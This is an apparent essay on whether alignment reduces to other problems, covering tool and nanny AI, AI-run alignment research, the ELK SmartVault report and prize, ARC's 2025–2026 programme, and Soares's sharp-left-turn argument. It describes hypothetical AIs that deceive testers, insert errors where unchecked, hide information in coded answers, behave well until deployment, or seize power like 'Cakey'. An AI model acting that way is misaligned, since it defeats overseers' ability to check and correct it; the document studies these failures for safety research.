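People can now ask a language model Yudkowsky's question and get an answer. They also ask what they should do about their jobs, illnesses and marriages, and often get sensible advice, even though alignment remains unsolved.

Language models have learned a great deal from text about what people care about. Designers who tell a model to avoid side effects don't have to explain that a hard drive's gravitational pull doesn't count. This refutes a broad reading of FAI-completeness, on which designers would have to write out human values in full before a system could give good general advice.

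The narrow reading still holds, because it concerns an oracle whose answer to the code question is correct and trustworthy, and nobody has reason to think that any current model's answer is. The models are useful anyway, partly because the stakes are low. A programmer can run the suggested code to see whether it works, and a patient can get a second opinion. But low stakes seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they were, the models would already be producing sound designs for an aligned superintelligence that people hadn't dared to use, and it seems much more likely that the designs aren't sound.

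The narrow reading is also hard to test. A system that gets the code question wrong doesn't count as an oracle in the required sense, so no imperfect system can be a counterexample. A more informative case would be a system far beyond human ability that people could trust on every other difficult design question but that still got this one wrong. That would suggest that the code question is hard in its own right and that a system can be a very good oracle without being able to answer it.

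### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to reject it. Karnofsky called this kind of program a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. He expected that programmers could keep the two steps separate even in a very intelligent system. He argued that the tool would have no reason to mislead anyone, since neither of its steps instructs it to maximise anything in the world.

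Karnofsky added that a tool this intelligent could help so much with the theory of Friendly AI that it might make all earlier work on that theory irrelevant. This is essentially Yudkowsky's reduction with the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky was confident that Friendly AI is hard, so he inferred that a good enough oracle is hard too. Karnofsky inferred that there is an easier route to Friendly AI, because he was confident that tools are the normal way to build software. The reduction doesn't show which of them was right. Karnofsky didn't think the direct route was easy, and he put the chance of disaster on switching on an AI above 90% even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the argument that its goals were friendly. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

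Yudkowsky replied that year that tools and agents need some of the same internal parts: a model of the world, a way to locate the user in that model, and a way to find good plans without examining every possible one. The display step is also difficult. A chess program's actual reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a user who receives a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein may have no way to confirm that it works. Rewarding the tool for leaving the user with accurate beliefs is not enough either, because a harmful report can make itself true. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool reports that nothing can be done. If the patient then gives up treatment and dies, the report has come true and the request has been met, since the disease is gone at no cost.

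These examples show that a safe tool requires some of the same work as a safe agent, but FAI-completeness would mean that it requires all of it. LessWrong's entry argues that a tool must be FAI-complete because so many of its decisions could go catastrophically wrong, such as how much computing power to use or how to present an answer. But listing these failures doesn't show that making a tool safe would also solve the problem of making an agent safe. Someone might avoid all of them with crude limits on computing power and on the questions allowed, without learning how to build an agent that people could trust.

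Language models don't fit either side's argument well. As Karnofsky expected, their developers didn't write a utility function for them, and most people first used them as tools. But nobody can display the calculation behind an answer as he described, because it is spread over billions of trained numbers. Karnofsky did allow that some routes to very intelligent AI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode, though he thought most of those routes would rule out Friendliness theory too. A model can also easily be turned into an agent by adding a program that carries out the commands it suggests, and companies now sell such agents. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power quickly, and thought the remedy was security against reckless developers.

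### Nanny AI

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested building a global "AI nanny", a moderately superhuman system that would keep more advanced AI from appearing until people understood it better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, replied in *Intelligence Explosion* that building one could require solving all the problems of Friendly AI.

Their claim is more plausible for an AI nanny than for an oracle, because people can't restrict a nanny to harmless answers. A nanny would have to watch research worldwide, decide which projects were dangerous, stop them without doing great damage, and eventually give up its power.

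Even so, a working nanny would give people only time. They could not ask it for a Friendly AI, and they would still have all the alignment work ahead of them. The nanny is alignment-hard only if building it requires solving alignment, and "could require" is a weaker claim. Whether its builders would have to solve alignment depends on their method. If they had to specify the nanny's goals by hand, they would need a theory of goals that could serve for other systems too, but if they trained it and it happened to work, they might learn almost nothing they could reuse.

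### AI that does alignment research

OpenAI published a three-part plan in 2022: train models on human feedback, use AI to help people evaluate AI, and eventually have AI do alignment research. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* describes AI assistants that would become better than humans at this research, and that people would use to align still more powerful assistants. Rob Bensinger, writing up the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, called the approach a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They disagreed with it but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish a plan.

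If such an AI did good research and people could rely on the results, the alignment problem would clearly reduce to building that AI. OpenAI hoped this would be easier, since a fairly narrow system might contribute to alignment research without being general enough to be dangerous. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* argues that this is implausible because people have called much easier problems "AGI-complete" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and research is widely thought to need general reasoning.

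When a commenter asked which problems these were, the post's author suggested self-driving cars, visual object detection, self-replicating machines and robots that work with humans, but admitted to not having seen a rigorous treatment of AGI-completeness. The author also offered to bet that AI would be able to drive from New York to San Francisco no later than three months after it could make a contribution to alignment comparable to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

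At least two of the four examples now count against the argument. Phones detect objects, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities using systems built for driving. Neither task needed an AI that could also do research.

The objection doesn't depend on those examples, though. It is that AI won't be able to do alignment research before it can do serious harm, which OpenAI acknowledged might be true. The algorithms that Claude found in October 2026 are some evidence on this. The critics were right that original research would come from general systems. But those systems did first-rate research without taking over the world, so there is at least some gap between being able to do research and being impossible to control.

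It is less clear how much of alignment research falls into that gap. People can check some of it by verifying a proof, rerunning an experiment, or testing a new detector on models in which they have planted a flaw. It's much harder to judge whether a method will keep working on systems more capable than any that exist. An AI with bad goals could do excellent work where people can check it and insert errors where they can't. An AI researcher limited to work that people can check is probably much easier to make safe than an unrestricted agent, for the same reason that a limited oracle is. That may not be true of an AI researcher that people rely on for work they can't check.

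The plan also has to work in time. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* lists six steps that must all succeed, the first five before anyone else builds an unaligned AGI. If the steps were independent and each had a 90% chance of success, the plan would have a 53% chance; at 80% each, it would have a 26% chance. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* warns that AI research assistants are likely to speed up capabilities work too, perhaps more than alignment work, which would leave less time for every step. When OpenAI set up a team to pursue the approach in 2023, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed OpenAI's willingness to change course but said it was unclear how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

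### Tasks once called AI-complete

People have had much longer to see how "AI-complete" tasks turn out. Language models can now easily tell which way the author of a political text leans, which was Mallery's example in 1988. The same models translate, write programs and describe photographs.

This partly supports the people who coined and used the label. They thought these tasks depended on a common core, and one kind of general model did become good at many of them together. If alignment problems also have a common core, one advance might solve several of them.

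But narrow programs such as spam filters, face detectors and rough translators had already done useful work on many of the same tasks without a general solution. It is also hard to test whether a list of AI-complete tasks is right, because people tend to revise it afterwards. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in an essay on the ethics of AI, mention the suggestion that an ability stops counting as intelligence once researchers know how to give it to a machine, as happened with chess after Deep Blue beat the world champion. If people remove a task from the AI-complete list whenever a machine manages it, no machine's success can show that the list was wrong.

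Researchers made progress on translation and word prediction because they could compare a model's output with a human translation, or with the word that actually came next, and train the model to improve its score. This may be the most important difference from alignment, where a good test score is less informative because a system that deceives its testers can also get one. The eventual success of general models at many tasks that had looked impossibly broad is therefore only weak evidence that the same methods will produce an alignment technique that covers every failure.

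## Would eliciting a model's knowledge solve alignment?

A system that deceives its testers knows something they don't. If developers could access that knowledge directly, they wouldn't have to infer it from the system's behaviour. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues posed it in their report on the SmartVault and called it a good candidate for the subproblem that contains all the "real meat" of alignment. That comes close to calling it alignment-hard, although they also call ELK much narrower than alignment.

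### Two ways to answer a question

The SmartVault's predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Suppose a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond. The predictor's calculations must account for the picture, or the forecast would have been wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

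The reporter is hard to train because people can't supply correct answers about tampering they can't detect. They can train it on questions about cases where a weak AI operates the vault, since they can follow everything that happens in those cases. Then they have to hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault.

Christiano and colleagues work out what the reporter might learn by assuming that both the predictor and the people reason with *Bayes nets*, networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A *direct translator* is a reporter that searches those points for the diamond and gives the matching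 human answer. A *human simulator* is a reporter that uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
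| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, where both reporters are always right. Their loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is identical, so the data don't favor either. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 100,000, the data favor the human simulator, which copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator's correct answers in those cases count as errors.

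Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the problem using the example of a language model that always calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. The model tells the questioner that it is completely honest. When asked for an important superintelligent insight, it replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems.

### What would count as a solution

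Christiano and colleagues start with an ordinary model and ask for a modified version that can also answer questions. Training it should take a similar amount of computation, and the finished model has to meet three conditions:

- It runs in about the same time as the original.
- It has about the same loss on the original task when nobody asks it anything.
- It never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

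The limits on resources are meant to keep the honest model competitive. The last condition depends on what it means for a model to know something. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of this, so they look for clear cases, where the question is about something concrete in the world, the model can predict how people use the words in it, and the model's success at its task depends on the fact in question. A model that predicts footage of a diamond because it expects a thief to leave a convincing fake would meet all three criteria.

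They then look for a solution by playing a game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* describes a possible predictor for which the strategy could produce a bad reporter. The breaker's story doesn't have to be likely. If the predictor could work that way and the builder can't find a flaw in the story, the strategy has failed.

Training on easy questions fails because it could produce the human simulator. The builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and label the results. Say the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer makes mistakes in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks all 100. It makes no avoidable mistakes in training, but it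 misses an attack that exploits physics nobody has discovered. If the builder uses AI assistants to teach people the physics, the breaker can reply that the vault's AI may learn such facts in training much more efficiently than anyone can explain them. The assistants might then need far more compute than the vault's AI.

Other strategies penalise some feature that the human simulator is likely to have. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so the builder could penalise complexity. But the predictor might be so large and alien that translating it is even more complex. The builder could instead penalise late answers, because the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the human simulator must wait for the footage. To defeat this, the breaker describes a robber who rigs the camera perfectly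 and only later decides whether to steal anything. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible may therefore say "safe" at that point.

Every strategy in the report fails on at least one counterexample, but this is weak evidence about how the strategies would perform on real models. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its method may completely miss approaches that exploit the structure of realistic models. But the method lets researchers reject a bad idea on paper in an afternoon, without building it.

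### Specification failure and the chain of delegates

In the vault example, a working reporter would remove the specification failure that comes from judging plans by their footage, because the owner would reward plans that actually leave the diamond in the vault. But that reward would still omit everything else the owner cares about.

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to *narrow elicitation*, which is ELK restricted to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous right answer. If someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, the reporter must not say that nothing has happened to the chair. It doesn't have to settle whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. Asking how good a future would be is far outside the scope of narrow elicitation. More ambitious elicitation would have to deal with such questions, and with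 concepts that nobody has yet.

To get from narrow answers to a goal for a powerful AI, they suggest a chain of delegation:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts the world that each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain a version of the owner as they would be tomorrow.
2. The owner asks narrow questions about what happened to each version. Perhaps one got dinner and another missed a meal.
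3. The owner picks the version they would most like to hand their decisions to.
4. The AI predicts which later version that person would pick in turn, then which one *that* person would pick, and so on for a long time.
5. The AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would rate most highly.

The owner judges only the next 24 hours. People further along the chain have had time to learn and reflect, so they can judge things that the owner doesn't yet understand. The AI needs to keep people safe and acquire resources and influence that they can use once they have worked out what they want. It can do this without knowing in detail what that will be.

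This requires several assumptions. It has to be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI acquires influence. People have to accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to decide what is good. The AI has to understand the basics of what people want, and the people in the chain have to be sensible enough to follow reasoning about as complicated as the report's own.

Small risks also add up over a long chain. If each daily handover has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, a 30-year chain has only about a 33% chance of avoiding one. If the risk is 1 in a million, that chance is about 99%. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, since what they do today shapes who they will be tomorrow.

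That's true, but an AI that follows this procedure searches through millions of possible tomorrows for the person who looks most trustworthy, which nobody does in ordinary life. Such a search is good at finding people who look trustworthy but aren't. Christiano and colleagues mention this possible "adverse selection" in a note, and suggest that the owner could delegate to a spread of possible people instead of a single favourite. They also want people in one possible future to judge a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a world easy to please.

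With all of this in place, narrow elicitation would cover specification failure. But that result depends heavily on the chain, which its inventors present as an illustration that isn't meant to be precise or even necessarily desirable.

### Deception

ELK relies on questions about consequences because questions about whether a system is lying or what it is trying to do are hard to make precise. If the reporter's output indicates that the diamond will be gone, the owner doesn't need to know why the AI proposed the plan.

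The system from the earlier example, which stops every staged burglary and then lets the first real thief take the diamond, shows the limits of eliciting knowledge. During a staged burglary, an honest reporter correctly says that the diamond will be safe. If the developers also asked whether the burglars are actors, they would learn that the system can tell, which is a useful warning but doesn't show what the system will do with a real thief. They could ask what would happen if a real thief came, but nobody is sure that ELK would extend to hypothetical questions. Once a real thief arrives, the reporter would reveal the theft, provided that somebody asks before the AI acts. Eliciting knowledge therefore covers deception well when people check each important plan in advance, and less well when they want to use a test to predict later behaviour.

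ARC still takes this approach. In the comments on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reply on ARC's behalf describes a tool that would use a model's internal workings to estimate the chance that "something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident". The estimate would jump when the model began trying to take over, even though the tool has no concept of "trying".

A competent takeover might leave nothing for investigators to find. The reply suggests asking what they would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. It says that being able to answer such questions would achieve most of what ARC is after, and that nobody could do it without overcoming the central difficulties of alignment. It adds that the method would still be far from fully reliable. The cost inequality connects the first two claims, because if answering such questions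 leaves only a little work to do, most of the difficulty of alignment must lie in learning to answer them.

### Inner misalignment

Christiano and colleagues accept that even if every step of their plan goes as intended, training could still produce a system that behaves well until deployment and catastrophically afterwards.

A reporter attached to that system would help. In the vault fire, the system whose goal is a shut door knows that the owner won't be able to get in, so an honest reporter would say so if asked. The owner would then know about the failure, but the system would still have the wrong goal and the diamond would still be in the burning building.

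Christiano and colleagues expect the techniques that solve ELK to apply directly to systems that only pretend to be aligned. In both cases, two candidates have the same loss, and something in training must favour the honest one. Even so, a solution to the first problem needn't solve the second. For example, a penalty might favour direct translators because they can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but a loyal agent needn't have a similar advantage over a disloyal one.

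Inner misalignment can also affect the model that people are trying to question. An appendix to the report deals with *learned optimisers*, which are trained models that run their own process of search or learning. For example, a predictor might identify the objects in a scene and train a small model to simulate how they move. The small model would then hold knowledge of its own, which would differ from scene to scene. To report that knowledge, the reporter would have to solve ELK again for each small model. Training might instead produce a reporter that builds an inner reporter to answer as a person would, which would repeat the original problem at the level of the small model.

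The appendix offers some tentative responses. Training could find the inner learner and describe it to people, who would apply ELK to it themselves. Training could also require the reporter to give evidence that its answer is good, such as a demonstration that the answer comes from the fastest method that does well on a broad range of questions. Or whatever makes the outer reporter honest might also make the inner one honest, without extra work. Christiano and colleagues doubt the last idea for a model that reasons about how to get a low loss, because a powerful model probably knows whether a question could have come up in training and may answer differently if it couldn't.

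They say they have very little idea how hard this part is. It might be straightforward once people know how to match a predictor's concepts to their own, a problem they call *ontology identification*, or it might contain most of the difficulty. Nearly all of the report is about ontology identification, and they can't say whether that is 50% or 5% of what remains of ELK. If it's 5%, solving every problem in the main text would still leave 95% of the remaining work on ELK.

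### What narrow elicitation leaves out

Narrow elicitation can't detect subtle manipulation. In an example from the report, someone watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer chose because it would make people value paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer can find nothing wrong with how they reached that decision, so no question they know how to ask would expose the advertisement. A narrow reporter can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons beyond human understanding from chance.

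Christiano and colleagues want to solve this by averaging over the people the viewer might become, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the manipulation worked. Before watching, the viewer would have been equally happy to see any of perhaps a thousand advertisements. If 999 of the resulting people think paperclips are a waste of a life, the AI should treat the remaining one's view as a fluke, not as the result of mature reflection.

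But the AI then has to work out what would have happened if the viewer had seen something else. This is manageable when the AI is choosing among its own actions, because it has to predict their consequences anyway. It's much harder when another agent, such as the marketer, makes the choice. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that these counterfactual questions would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK.

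Averaging can also give the wrong answer. People need a certain kind of air, and slightly different air might drive them mad so slowly that nobody notices. If the AI averages over many possible atmospheres, most of the resulting people are mad, and their opinions outweigh those of the few who breathed normal air. The proposed remedy is a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to. Christiano and colleagues count this as a general challenge for any fast-changing society, not as an alignment problem. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it makes the remainder smaller only by definition, and the people in the chain would still go mad.

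### How much work would remain?

The report uses an AI called Cakey to show where ELK fits into a larger plan. Cakey's developers train it to bake cakes, which people rate from 1 to 10. Once it is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give it tens. To get Cakey's abilities without its goal, the developers would look for instructions that let a person with AI helpers bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be incomprehensible, like a huge physics simulation, so the developers would use ELK to find out what the simulation implies about things they care about, such as whether people are alive. They would then score possible futures with the help of the chain of delegates and train a new AI on the scores.

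ELK is one of four steps in this plan. Christiano and colleagues believe it contains much of the plan's difficulty because they looked at the more obvious hard cases for the other steps. That is an informed guess, but the other steps are also difficult. The search for instructions relies on imitative generalization, which they call speculative. The scoring step needs the delegation and the counterfactuals, and the last step is the one that can fail through inner misalignment.

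They also argue that ELK is hard to avoid. They imagine AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania while people are unable to find out whether it makes drones that will kill everyone. Nobody they had spoken to expected to be comfortable with that. Optimists thought either that ELK would turn out to be easy or that weaker AI systems would find a way around it. This is a good reason to work on ELK, but it concerns whether ELK is necessary for alignment, whereas an alignment-hard technique has to be close to *sufficient*.

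A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raises a more basic objection to any method that studies the inside of a model. Following an instruction literally may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on who gave it and why, and those facts aren't in the model's weights. Something outside the model therefore has to determine which differences in its calculations matter. The chain of delegates is meant to do that by having people decide what matters as they go along. If the chain doesn't work, people still wouldn't know what to ask, even if they had a perfect reporter.

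How much would remain therefore depends heavily on the standard. The remainder might be modest by Carlsmith's standard, which requires developers to avoid losing control and gain safe access to the main benefits. Developers can already train models that produce useful plans, and a trustworthy reporter would let them reject any plan that killed, imprisoned or deceived people in ways they could name. They could proceed slowly and put off the philosophical questions. The remainder looks large by the worst-case, fully competitive standard that the report adopts, because it includes several open problems that nobody has reduced to ELK. ELK may well be the hardest single piece, but nobody has made the case that it is alignment-hard by the report's own standard.

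### The forecasts and the prize

Christiano and his two coauthors disagreed about the odds, and their report gives only his estimates. He put perhaps a 50% chance on a worst-case solution to ELK being possible and a 25% chance on major progress within a year. The 50% is the chance that a solution exists, not that anyone will find it in time. That estimate also predates a 2026 impossibility theorem about eliciting knowledge.

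In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving all the counterexamples that ARC had published so far. ARC then published new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

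The most popular idea was to reward a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers should help because they describe what is really happening. But a dishonest reporter could hide information in its answers. For example, if people can't tell what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, the reporter can make up details about it as a code for the second AI. ARC could rule out obviously irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open many relevant details that the reporter could use in the same way.

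Another entry proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. In a series of thefts where the thief puts up the fake picture a little faster each time, the picture eventually goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator then switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps answering "stolen". ARC objected that nobody knows how to tell from the predictor's internals whether a change in the world is small. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes.

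Several entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model that is honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small adjustments. ARC replied that a predictor may start modelling the world in a completely new way. The reporter could need to become much more complex to translate the new part, and adding a human simulator for that part might be easier.

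The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that most entries to its ELK contest explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap is some evidence that the obvious ideas had run out. It is weaker evidence that ELK is unsolvable, because entries had to work even in the worst case, and ARC could rule out the prize-winning ones only by making additional pessimistic assumptions.

### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

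The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept its worst-case aim but changed its approach. It spent several years looking for the reasons behind a model's outputs, partly to notice when a familiar output came about in an unfamiliar way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible through random sampling. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a 2025 review of technical AI safety, still lists the worst case as the programme's target.

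Sampling means running a model on many inputs and counting how often something happens. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. But if the model handled a billion requests a day, it would fail this way about once a day. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the model's weights instead, without needing to see an example of the failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

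*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method that beats sampling for a simple type of network, on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into them, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. He also explains why ARC plans to watch models while they train. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a model's weights could end up like that, nobody could make sense of them after training.

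In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bases the programme on two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He describes the work mainly as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20–30% chance.

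The 10% is about a different programme from the 50% given in 2021 and includes a deadline, so it isn't an update of that figure. Both figures leave out most of what would have to follow. Winer lists "something to align to" among the ingredients the plan needs. His preferred version is an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self, which is close to the chain of delegates. He suspects that ARC's tools could train a model to do this if they work at all. But he considers this the most neglected part of the agenda, and expects it to be years before ARC can test any technique for it.

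## Does making an AI honest already require being able to choose its goals?

ELK research tries to get honest answers out of an AI whose goals may be bad. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that anyone who could keep a very capable AI truthful would already know how to give it a goal of their choosing, which he considers the hard part of alignment. If he is right, making an AI honest is nearly as hard as aligning it. His argument is fairly strong if honesty has to be one of the AI's goals, but developers might be able to get honest answers without making honesty a goal.

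### Truth and diamonds

Soares expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities start to carry over to situations far from their training, but any alignment they had carries over much less well. He compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people clever enough to invent birth control.

Soares then imagines a researcher who wants to train AIs to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. He responds with a simpler task: building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody would want such a machine, but building it would show whether people can control what a very capable AI aims at. He thinks they have basically no idea how to do this. They could reward an AI for making diamonds in many training environments, and it would make diamond-like things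 there, but after the sharp left turn it would do something else. He thinks preventing that would be an enormous advance, and that keeping such an AI truthful would be one for the same reason.

Truth is also harder to define than diamond, which is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. To define a truthful answer, people must specify what counts as communicating, what the listener ends up believing, which translations of an alien concept are manipulative, and what an honest speaker may leave out. For example, if a thief stole the diamond together with its pedestal, an AI's report that "the diamond is on its pedestal" would be true but misleading.

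As a reduction, the argument has three premises:

1. A very capable AI stays truthful only if truthfulness is a goal it pursues.
2. Developers who can give it that goal, and make the goal last, can do the same with other goals.
3. Being able to do that is the hard part of alignment.
4. Therefore, a truthful AI would leave only a small remainder.

Premise 3 needs some qualification. Soares says that developers would also have to choose a good goal for the AI and make it *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. In a later discussion about GPT-4, he put "picking something worth optimizing for" at less than 20% of the problem. If alignment takes 100 units of work, and corrigibility is left aside, making an AI truthful would take at least 80.

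Premise 2 is about a method, so it assumes the developers know why their AI is truthful. If they got one truthful AI by luck, they would have to ask it how to set other goals, which is Yudkowsky's oracle argument again. A commenter on the post also suggested that the way to get through a sharp left turn may depend on which values people want the AI to have. If so, a method that worked for truth might not work for diamonds.

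Soares makes one exception, saying that truthfulness might be more likely than other properties to survive a jump in ability. Accurate beliefs probably would survive, because they help with almost any goal. But that only gives an AI a reason to know the truth, and a deceptive system has the same reason.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which Soares doesn't argue for separately when he discusses truthful AI. He assumes that a truthful AI is one that developers have directed at truth-telling.

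He also warns that the people in his dialogues are imaginary versions of real researchers, and that he has probably misunderstood some of their proposals. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthful AI he was criticising, replied in the comments that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. Cotton-Barratt hoped that norms of truthfulness would leave society better placed to deal with hard problems, and that the topic would attract people who wouldn't otherwise work on alignment. He expected some of the hard parts of truthfulness to overlap with the hard parts of alignment. This claim is much weaker than a reduction, since solving one problem can leave most of the other unsolved even when they share some difficulties.

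Several commenters thought the diamond machine was less hopeless than Soares did. One expected ordinary training to work because "diamond" is a natural concept that would stay useful after an AI discovered deeper physics, just as "apple" did after quantum mechanics. Another thought evolution was the wrong comparison because it shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding but didn't train their goals directly. This commenter thought AI training was more like a child growing up to love dogs, who probably wouldn't wipe them out if given enormous power as an adult. Someone else objected that people also behave in unexpected ways once they leave the environment they grew up in.

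If the optimists are right, the reduction still holds, but goals would be easier to set than Soares thinks, and developers could make an AI honest by giving it honesty as a goal.

### Does a reporter need goals of its own?

In ELK, the AI doesn't have to be honest, because a separate reporter answers questions about what it knows. The reporter would reveal when the AI first considered deceiving people. A third system would use that information to provoke the bad behaviour during training, so that training could remove it. Soares has another argument against this plan, which he puts to an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

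Soares thinks the sharp left turn would defeat this. Human technology advanced rapidly because of culture, with little change in people's genes. An AI might likewise improve by some means other than *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's numbers used in ordinary training. Developers might then be unable to train the bad behaviour out quickly. The AI's concepts could also change too fast for the reporter to keep up. He imagines someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. They decode the visual cortex and understand what they see fairly well as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and their scans are little help in reading its thoughts about topology.

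A reporter that did keep up would have to understand an alien mind. Soares expects this to take so much ability that the reporter would probably have to go through a sharp left turn too. Developers would then need a way to keep the reporter accurate while its own abilities grew rapidly, which is the problem of truthful AI again.

Christiano replied that ARC wants to update the reporter at every step of gradient descent, as the model changes a little at a time, rather than have another AI try to decode the model from outside. The researchers usually consider a single step and ask how, assuming the reporter was good before it, they could find one that is good after it. On this picture, the reporter never has to work out a finished, alien model from nothing.

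Christiano agreed that abilities might also come from other sources, and said ARC often thinks about them. A model might run its own search, for instance for hypotheses that fit its data. He thought aligning that search would be much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't reach it directly. They would have to reward the model for aligning its own search, and an aligned search would have to be almost as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Patterns of thought might also compete inside a model until those best at gaining influence take over, whether or not they are useful. He found this case trickier because developers have less control over it. One option would be for the model to run deliberate searches more powerful than this accidental one.

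A model might also choose how to think, or design new algorithms that bring their own risks. Christiano hoped that a model aligned so far would try to stay aligned. It might fail, but he would treat that much like the alignment problems future humans may face, and try to leave the model well prepared. He thought some of these problems were real, but saw none that would make the approach fail.

He also complained that the objection was too vague to test. ARC describes abilities that would carry over far beyond training, such as longer chains of valid deduction or learning by trial and error in a new environment, and then checks whether a proposed reporter would carry over too. He wanted Soares to describe what an AI might be computing after a sharp left turn and why a reporter would stop tracking it. Without that, the objection seemed to him to amount to "you might not be able to solve ELK".

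Soares could answer that truly alien thinking won't resemble any example people can write down. Christiano's partial reply was that researchers can take a known fact about reasoning, pretend that nobody has discovered it, and ask whether their method would still work on an AI that relies on it.

One commenter described a language model that has finished training, so its weights no longer change, but that can still store notes. It writes down hypotheses, tests them, records the results, and learns to write better prompts for itself, perhaps in a private code. The whole system could become much more capable without further gradient descent, while the reporter stayed the same. This is a problem for a reporter that developers update only during training. The reporter might still work, because the model has to read a note before acting on it, and the reporter has access to the calculations that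 result. But nobody knows whether it could translate ideas that first appeared in the notes.

### Is making the problem concrete the hard part?

Wentworth thought Christiano was assuming that stating the problem faithfully and concretely "is not itself the hard part". If it is the hard part, a method that works only on concrete difficulties will fail. Wentworth would look for failures that feel similar across many proposals, try to formalise what they have in common, and mostly ignore proposals that don't address it. He compared Christiano's approach to insisting that nobody knows whether an updated vaccine works until after a large clinical trial.

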